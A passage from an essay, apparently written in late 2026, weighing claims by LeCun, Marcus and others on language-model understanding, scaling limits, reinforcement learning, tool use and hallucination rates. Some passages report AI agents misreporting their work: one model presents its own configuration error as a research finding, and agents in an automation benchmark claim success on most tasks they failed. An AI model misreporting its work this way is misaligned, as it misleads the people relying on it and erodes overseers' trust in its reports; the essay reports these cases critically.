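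His conclusion has hardly changed. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports him saying in July 2026 that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. His view of their abilities has changed more. In May 2024 he told the Financial Times that they had a "very limited understanding of logic" and "do not understand the physical world", as quoted in Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence*. In Seoul he said that they were excellent at mathematics and programming because these subjects involve predictable sequences. That does not seem to explain the 3-SAT algorithm, which contradicted what most experts expected.

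He has also become more careful about which systems he means. In his conversation with Manyika, he said that a "pure LLM" cannot search for a good answer, and that systems which generate many candidates and choose among them are no longer pure. The distinction is technically fair, but it means his claim applies to fewer and fewer of the systems people use. Kambhampati's separate class for reasoning models had much the same effect.

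Like LeCun, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum argues that building a thinking machine will take more than language, though he considers language models useful for studying how people process language. Tenenbaum (2026) bases this argument partly on brain scans, which show language working separately from other kinds of thought. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, describes new evidence from LeCun, a study he posted with Randall Balestriero in October. They report that a small model with well-chosen data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If so, the right data can matter more than size, but the study doesn't establish the limit of what a model could learn from text.

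LeCun's 2026 position is therefore narrower than his 2022 claim. His table example was about what a model could know, and it failed because people's writing contains far more about the physical world than he assumed. He now puts more weight on prediction and action, where his case is much stronger. If a robot built on a world model learned new household jobs from much less practice than one built on a language model, that would be good evidence for his approach, and the opposite result would be good evidence against it.

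## The claim that scaling was running out

LeCun argued that language models learn from the wrong kind of data, while Marcus doubted that larger models and more data would keep helping for long. His 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, is probably the best-known statement of that doubt. In it, he predicted both that progress would slow down and that making models larger would never be enough to produce general intelligence. These predictions are easy to confuse, but the second could be true even if progress continued by other means.

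### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. If developers increase the model's size and its training data in the right proportions, the loss L depends on the compute C roughly like this:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Another 11% reduction requires another tenfold increase, and halving the loss requires 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Diminishing returns were therefore part of the scaling law from the start. Companies still built larger models because the returns, though shrinking, were predictable. Marcus's objection that such laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever" is fair, because a curve fitted to past models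 may not fit larger ones.

A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has gained any particular ability, because loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a multiplication problem. If the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to almost 100%, its loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but its average loss falls by only 0.0046, which would barely show on a graph. Another model could lower its average loss by the same amount by predicting commas slightly better.

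Marcus made a version of this objection in 2022, writing that the measures that had improved concerned word prediction and had little to do with "genuine comprehension". Since then, researchers have found a closer link between compute and test scores than many expected. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) showed that a simple formula can predict accuracy on several popular tests from the training budget, provided the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. The formula works for existing tests but doesn't predict what else a model will be able to do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

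### Marcus's essay, item by item

Marcus had some evidence for diminishing returns. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had built models even larger than GPT-3 and found that scaling began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Google researchers concluded that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. A year later, GPT-4 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-3 on MMLU and did much better at reasoning, so the remark soon proved wrong as a warning about ability.

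He also wrote that GPT-3 could not combine information from basic web searches. This was true, since GPT-3 as first released could not search the web, but it was little evidence of what such models could learn to do. By early 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research agent was searching the web and writing long reports from what it found. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, published around then, Marcus conceded that he had not anticipated in his essay how well such a system might work, though he added that one Deep Research report, about tariffs, had apparently contained invented numbers.

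His example of GPT-3's trouble with everyday events was a story about a thirsty person with a bad cold who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." Stories in which someone sniffs a suspicious drink often end badly, and GPT-3 seems to have followed that pattern even though the drink was harmless. Current models rarely make mistakes this crude.

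Marcus relied most heavily on a contest to play NetHack, a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects objects and fights monsters. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise the map. At the end of 2021, a system based entirely on explicit rules beat the best deep learning entries, by a score that Marcus gave as 3 to 1. He suspected that it won because deep learning handles new situations poorly.

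The result still holds for the programs that took part. But the deep learning entries were networks built to play NetHack, not large language models, so only a rematch would show how current models compare with the winner. His explanation has aged worse. The secret games of ARC-AGI-3 also put a model in an unfamiliar world, and GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted harness, was usually more efficient at them than the median person. NetHack games are much longer, so this doesn't replace a rematch, but it is evidence against the idea that neural networks can't handle new worlds.

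In the essay, Marcus proposed bringing back symbols, by which he means codes that stand for things, together with exact rules for processing them. For example, if x = y + 2 and y = 12, then x = 14, whether x is a price or a temperature. He wanted to combine such rules with neural networks in hybrids now usually called neurosymbolic systems. He argued that much human knowledge, from recipes to history, exists mainly in symbolic form, so it would be foolish to relearn it all from scratch. This was an odd argument against language models, which learn from exactly that kind of text. He also said that deep learning struggled with arithmetic, a criticism that is outdated for models that can write out their steps. His stronger arguments were that explicit rules are more reliable and easier to verify, and that people can't see why a neural network makes its decisions. Both still largely hold, despite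 some progress in looking inside networks.

Marcus graded his own essay in March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He judged nearly all of about twenty statements "still true" or "pending", and concluded that the essay was "right on the money". Many of these statements, such as the one that AI attracts a lot of hype, were very unlikely to prove false within two years. He did not grade his points about diminishing returns, the web searches or the NetHack contest, although they were among the easiest to check.

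| Statement in the 2022 essay | Marcus's mark in 2024 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is perhaps approaching diminishing returns | None | Wrong about ability |
| GPT-3 can't combine information from web searches | None | Outdated |
| GPT-3 can't reason about everyday events | None | Outdated |
| Rules beat deep learning at NetHack | None | True of the 2021 entries, but his explanation is outdated |
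| Scaling laws may not hold forever | "Still true" | Standing |
| Predicting words is not deep comprehension | "Still true" | Untestable as stated |
| Hybrids are the best way forward | "Pending/still true" | Partly borne out |

### The slowdown in pretraining

In late 2024 the press began reporting that larger pretraining runs were producing disappointing models. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes two possible reasons. Developers may have been running out of good text, or adding more of it may have stopped helping much. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which had the largest pretraining runs known at the time, did not seem dramatically better than models trained with far less compute.

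Marcus saw this as vindication. He noted in early 2025 that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were saying similar things about the limits of scaling. By his account, GPT-4 was the only great leap across the board since his essay.

OpenAI's figures later showed that the reports had been largely right about the company. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI code that had been kept out of their training. He wanted AI companies to agree on limits based partly on this measure, so that models would not advance faster than the companies' ability to monitor them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that the loss fell by only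 about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

Pretraining had nearly stalled at OpenAI, the leading company, but its models kept improving. In those same years they learned to solve obfuscated planning problems, passed the first ARC test and reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad.

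In 2026 pretraining began to improve again. Cotra and colleagues date the change to February, after which the loss fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. METR's range for that ratio is roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. But if the figures are even roughly right, the slowdown of 2024 was temporary.

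### What reinforcement learning added

Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December with the company's own figures. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The table below uses numbers from his charts as given in a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

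| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses are comparable only within a company. The capability score combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the general method, which puts each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. Researchers can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

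GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4o and gained only 10 points over it. If companies had agreed in 2024 not to let loss fall below 0.89, they could not have built GPT-4.5 but could still have built o3, which scores higher. The three Claude Sonnets also improved by more than 10 points at the same loss.

This is strong evidence that most of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning and the longer written reasoning it makes useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that reasoning models had sped up progress on three of four measures.

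Pachocki (2026) gives pretraining more of the credit, writing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. The way reinforcement learning works partly supports this view, because a model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries can improve, but one that never solves it gets no useful signal. Better pretraining lets a model occasionally solve some problems it would otherwise never solve. Redwood Research suspected that GPT-4.5 had not had very effective reinforcement learning. If so, its 137 understates what its pretraining made possible.

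The capability indexes show no break in early 2026 to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports that METR researchers offered a hypothesis on 5 December to explain this. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. If they are right, OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use of output tokens until 2025 and mainly from lower loss afterwards, while total progress on the indexes stayed fairly steady.

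In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with its research. nostalgebraist asks why reinforcement learning couldn't have caused both speed-ups, with the effect reaching Anthropic a year later. The data are too sparse to decide, but the question is a good one, since nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to AI assistance.

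### Larger runs or better methods

The improvement in pretraining since early 2026 could come from larger runs or from better use of the same compute. At OpenAI, larger runs probably account for a good part of it. By the 2020 formula, reducing loss from 0.904 to 0.761 would take about 30 times the compute, though the formula came from experiments on web text and may not fit OpenAI's code. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and hardware at once. That would explain a sudden fall in loss even if the speed of progress had not changed lastingly.

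This explanation fits Anthropic less well. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply there points out that the very largest Claude models may still have exceeded it. Outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵. Under the 2020 formula, five times as much compute would lower the loss by only about 8%, a drop that could hardly explain the difference between GPT-4 and a leading model of 2026.

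Kaplan concludes that better methods have dominated the growth in ability. Outside estimates also suggest that methods improve quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a fall of about sixfold a year. At that rate, two years of better methods have the same effect as 36 times the compute. But an earlier study described by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, found that growth in compute contributed more than new algorithms.

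"Better methods" also includes better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of data collection and model design, using one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and they warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of many of the new designs, which mainly helped by stopping very large training runs from breaking down.

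That makes it hard to divide the credit between scale and methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the two were also linked in experiments with older designs. Most of the efficiency gain it could account for came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind all the models in this dispute, and the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. A method that helps little in a small training run can therefore help a great deal in a large one. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

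### Whether code and proof checkers vindicate Marcus

Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that the later gains had needed new techniques, which counted in his favour, and that some of these techniques were neurosymbolic. His example was DeepSeek's R1, whose developers used a program with fixed rules to mark some of its answers during training. "Neurosymbolic for the win!" he wrote. A year earlier he had also claimed credit for retrieval, in which ordinary software looks up documents and adds them to a model's prompt. He had also praised AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a program that makes geometrical deductions.

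The same argument applies to the most important tools of 2026. A coding agent runs its programs in an ordinary interpreter, and Lean checks each step of a proof. Both the interpreter and Lean follow exact rules. If these systems count as neurosymbolic, hybrid systems have produced some of the most impressive results in AI.

Marcus's 2022 essay supports counting language models that write and run programs as hybrids. He used the term there for both AlphaGo, the Go program that combined neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves, and AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins. A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is a hybrid in the same sense, so he didn't have to widen his definition later to include it.

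R1 is harder to classify as neurosymbolic, because the rules that marked its answers during training are not part of the finished model, which produces one token after another like any other language model. Pretraining also applies a fixed rule, the loss formula, to compare each prediction with the correct token. If a rule for marking answers is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, then GPT-3 was neurosymbolic too, and Marcus was criticising the kind of system he recommended. The marking rules did matter, because they rewarded correct answers instead of plausible ones, but the system they improved was a neural network.

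In the essay, Marcus argued that hybrids were needed because symbols were far better than neural networks at reasoning through complicated situations, and deep learning alone would do poorly on new ones. If he was right, the best results in reasoning and planning should depend on tools. The next table sorts some of the main results by what the model could use while it worked.

| Result | Aids during the work | How people checked it |
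|---|---|---|
| o1-preview solves 97.8% of plain block problems | None | Plan validator |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 245 of 360 planning tasks | None | Plan validator |
| Gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | None, with proofs in ordinary language | Human graders |
| GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Software that preserves and condenses its reasoning | Rules of each game |
| Frieder's contest system scores 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 | Programs that the model writes and runs | Answer key |
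| Language models solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi | A program that splits up the task and counts votes | Rules of the puzzle |
| GPT-6 models design new proteins | Code and specialised models | Laboratory tests |
| Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | Lean and a mathematician | Lean and other checkers |

The first three results count against Marcus's reason. Without running any code, Gemini solved more planning tasks than any of the conventional planners, which are symbolic programs of the type he admired. At the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind reached a silver-medal score with systems that relied on Lean and a symbolic geometry program. A year later its model did better writing in ordinary language, without those symbolic tools, although the underlying model had also improved a great deal in the meantime.

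The last four results support his advice. Nobody could have relied on 17 million lines of proof without a program to check them, and a model that writes out a million moves without correction will almost certainly make a mistake. It is unclear whether tools contributed to the 3-SAT algorithm, since "no human input" rules out human guidance but not a code interpreter. Tools seem to matter most when a task is very long or a single error would ruin it. This is close to what Marcus said about reliability in 2022, but quite different from what he said about reasoning.

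### Credit for the model and for the system around it

When a model uses tools, its result depends on both the model and the surrounding software, called the harness. Experiments can show how much each contributes by changing one and keeping the other the same. With the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier. Switching to an adapted harness raised Astra's score to almost 100%.

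Improvements to the model and to the harness both made a large difference. The history of the tools is some evidence that the model mattered more. Python interpreters were as exact in 2022 as they are now, but GPT-3 could do little with one. Coding agents rely mostly on programs that human programmers had used for years, and the change was that a neural network learned to write useful instructions for them. Mathlib is a partial exception, because its contributors added a great deal of mathematics over the same period.

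Whether the model or its tools should get credit for a result depends on the claim being tested. Marcus's 2023 claim that language models "on their own remain stuck" was about the model alone, so only results without tools can test it. A company that wants working software has no reason to care whether the model or the code interpreter caught an error.

### Two verdicts

The claim that progress would stall has been refuted. Marcus hedged with "perhaps" in the text but not in the title, which readers naturally took to mean that the technology was close to its limits. The more specific reports in late 2024 that pretraining was yielding less than developers had hoped were accurate for OpenAI at the time but are now outdated.

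The claim that scaling alone will not suffice still stands. By late 2025, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus was describing the slogan "scale is all you need" as his real target. The 2022 essay supports this account, since it ends by arguing that no single approach to AI will ever be enough. Training a larger GPT-3 did not produce o3 or GPT-6, and GPT-4.5 showed that a larger pretraining run could by itself bring only modest gains. But nobody has fully tested the claim, because companies added reinforcement learning as soon as it worked, and no model combines the methods of 2022 with the compute of 2026.

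The failure of scaling alone does not mean that symbols were what was missing. Reinforcement learning supplied most of what pretraining lacked between GPT-4o and o3, and it is another way of training a neural network. Marcus predicted in 2022 that deep learning would prove to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs. "Tiny" was a poor guess, because a neural network generates the plans, programs and proofs that today's systems produce. Whether those systems deserve trust is a separate question.

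## The claim that they are unreliable

Marcus's 2022 warning that progress was slowing soon proved wrong, but his warning about trust in the same essay has held up much better. He thought deep learning was unfit for work where a single error can kill someone, and Kambhampati and Hofstadter also warned against relying too heavily on language models. The critics agreed that models make things up, that nobody can predict when, and that people shouldn't rely on them without checking their output when errors would have serious consequences.

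An unreliable model can still help prove the Riemann hypothesis, so testing for unreliability means measuring how often models make mistakes. Some researchers made the stronger claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Error rates can't settle that claim, because it also covers models that nobody has built yet.

### Why models make things up

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such answers to both stages of training.

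The usual explanation for false statements is that a model continues "Adam Kalai was born on" with a date because such sentences continue that way. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that any system that learns to imitate a large body of text will produce some falsehoods, even if the text contains none.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with judging them. Given a list of statements, half true and half false, you can use a model as a judge by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that wrote only true statements, with about the right frequencies, would therefore also be a good judge. They proved that after pretraining, a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in judging. A model can learn to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it can only guess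 a birthday it has never seen.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often this happens. If 20% of the birthdays in a body of text appear only once, roughly 20% of further questions about birthdays will concern people whose birthdays never appear in it. A model fresh from pretraining should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom be wrong about Einstein's, which appears often. The user sees an equally confident date in both cases.

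Other errors have a different cause. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains 2 or 3 Ds, probably because it reads tokens instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. Reasoning can fix counting mistakes like this, but it can't recover a birthday the model has never seen.

### A test that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model knows 60 of the answers and nothing about the other 40. If it guesses those 40, it will get about ten right.

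| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

With no penalty for errors, the guesser wins by ten points despite making 30 false statements. Even guessing a birthday, with a one in 365 chance of being right, scores more on average than leaving a blank. If each error loses k points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p > k/(1 + k), so guessing is worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is one point, and above 90% when it is nine.

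Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose penalizing wrong answers on these benchmarks and stating the required confidence in the instructions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies a similar pressure in training on human ratings, since raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

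The arithmetic proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but it doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in real models comes from that incentive. A company that wanted a more cautious model could already train one and accept a lower score.

### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

The best-known argument for the stronger claim is a mathematical proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a language model broadly, as any program that takes a piece of text and always returns an answer, and they assume that every question has exactly one correct answer. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

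Given a numbered list of models and an infinite numbered list of questions, one can define the correct answers so that every model is wrong at least once. The correct answer to question 1 is anything other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 is anything other than model 2's answer, and so on. If the correct answer to each question n instead differs from the answers of all the first n models, every model makes infinitely many errors. Model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every question after it.

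The proof is valid, but it has little to do with what makes chatbots hallucinate. Xu and colleagues chose its "correct answers" to contradict the models, so they aren't facts about birthdays or medicine. The proof also applies to every program that answers questions, including a pocket calculator, so it can't explain why language models make things up and calculators don't. Xu and colleagues argue that if hallucination is unavoidable in their simple formal world, it must be unavoidable in the more complicated real one. That doesn't follow, because the questions people ask may be much easier than the ones in the proof.

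The assumption of one correct answer matters most, because it means that "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could use a calculator and a database of questions with known answers, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be a poor assistant, but it is a language model by Xu and colleagues' definition. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining, whose probabilities match the patterns of their training text.

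*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts a stronger version of the theorem, in which a question may have several acceptable answers and every model makes infinitely many errors on a single set of truths. It disputes only the practical conclusion, because infinitely many errors can still be very rare. For example, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven among the first million whole numbers.

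The theorem therefore holds for programs that must answer every possible question. The popular version, that hallucination can never be removed from a language model, is false if the model may decline to answer. But nobody has built a model that answers as wide a range of questions as today's chatbots and never makes anything up.

### Measured rates

On the older tests, hallucination has become rare. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of GPT-4o with web search correctly answered 90% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and that GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1%. Failures fell by about half, and little room for improvement remains because the test has an estimated error rate of about 3%. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented subjects, the hallucination rate of GPT-5 models fell to around 1% even without search.

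Fan and colleagues wanted a test that was still difficult. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming, and had another model ask follow-up questions. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked up and read the sources. For programming, the judge looked for invented software packages and functions.

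| Test | Model | Web search | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o Search Preview | Yes | 10% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 with reasoning | Yes | 4.9% |
| LongFact | GPT-5 models | No | About 1% |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | About 60% |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | About 30% |
| HalluHard | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Yes | About 30% |

Web search halved Opus's error rate, but many errors remained. The model often cited a real, relevant source for something the source did not contain. Errors also became more common later in a conversation, as models built on their earlier mistakes.

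These figures don't mean that 30% of what a chatbot tells an ordinary user is false. Fan and colleagues tested models from 2025 on deliberately obscure material, and half of the research questions came from papers with no more than 30 citations. They also counted a claim as a hallucination if the cited source did not support it, even if the claim was true. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%.

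*HalluWorld* (2026) avoids arguments about sources by testing models in chess, simple grid worlds and computer terminals, where a program can check every fact. By May 2026 the leading models made almost no mistakes about what they had directly observed, but they still recalled earlier observations incorrectly and wrongly predicted the effects of actions.

Models rarely signal when they are guessing, which makes their error rate matter more. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a November study, found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a confident tone was little reason to trust an answer. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, hedging would identify the wrong one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some questions left out essential information, like asking when "the company" was founded without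 naming it. Models attempted 471 answers to such questions, and only 27 of those answers mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed. These results support the critics' complaint that failures are hard to predict, as does the fact that an irrelevant detail about small kiwis could mislead the models of 2024.

The newest models may be better. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness of its abilities is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He had it recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works. He checked the result himself and with other AI systems, and found no major errors. This is one user's experience, and AI checkers may miss the same things as the model they check,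 so it can't replace running HalluHard again.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Models can be unreliable in ways other than making things up. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help.

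Epoch graded the models' work against the requirements it sets for employees, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of them on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output tokens so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable put so much into the chart that it was hard to read.

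Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models did meet the standard Epoch expects of a contractor. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

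No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that work. A test that drops the tasks models can do will always make them look incapable. Bowman's objection to test sets built from a model's past mistakes is similar. The study also covers only one small organisation. Still, the 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores is good evidence that benchmarks miss something employers care about.

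Tests of other kinds of office work gave similar results, though they used older models. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers tasks that involve several office applications. In one analysis, Claude Opus reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. These false reports are worse for an employer than failures that the agent admits. Zapier sells automation software, so it has an interest in the subject, but false reports of success are easy to verify.

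### Hard theorems and routine tasks

AI can settle problems that defeated mathematicians for decades and still produce a cluttered chart. This difference is largely because a computer can check a proof. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts, and a checker such as Lean rejects all the bad ones. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 95%, and the failures harm nobody. Epoch's models had one attempt, and no program could check whether a chart was clear. Automatic checking also helps during training, because reinforcement learning can reward millions of correct proofs.

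Ordinary work also tends to involve many small requirements. If a report has 20 of them and a model meets each one 82% of the time, it will meet all 20 in only about 2% of its reports, assuming the failures are independent. Even at 97% for each requirement, it would meet all 20 only 54% of the time. Real failures are not independent, but the example shows how a model can score well on average and almost never finish a task to the required standard. Small errors make long plans fail in much the same way.

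Some requirements also go unstated, whereas the statement of a theorem includes every condition that a proof has to meet. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't warn her that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. A good accountant would have mentioned this without being asked.

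Models are also poor at detecting faults that no checker reports. Mollick found that Fable's first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, and that the second had turned into a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it had missed all of them until then. He wasn't sure whether to blame the model or his instructions, and his doubt is fair because people also produce dull work from vague requests.

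A task's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. A model's performance can differ even between two technical subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra set a record in math but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. "Routine" work is routine for an employee who has spent months learning what colleagues expect, and much of what that employee has learned is the kind of unwritten knowledge LeCun had in mind.

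### Where people still have to check

The claim that language models make things up still holds. The rate is far lower than it was when they answer short questions using web search, but it is still high for obscure subjects and long conversations. The claim that their failures are hard to predict also holds, since neither a confident tone nor a high benchmark score reliably shows that an answer or a piece of work is good.

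Marcus's warning about serious errors also still holds for models working unchecked. It doesn't rule out using them for important work when something else catches their mistakes, as Lean did for the Riemann proof. The evidence doesn't show that models will always need such checks, and Fable's average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds. If the two rounds are comparable, it would be risky to claim that models can never do these tasks to an employee's standard.

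## Bets and dated forecasts

Much of the dispute over the earlier claims was about what words such as "reason" and "plan" mean. A bet avoids some of this trouble because both sides have to agree on a test and a date beforehand. In June 2022 Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten made a bet with one of his readers in which one test was whether AI could draw a llama with a bell on its tail.

### Five pictures in three years

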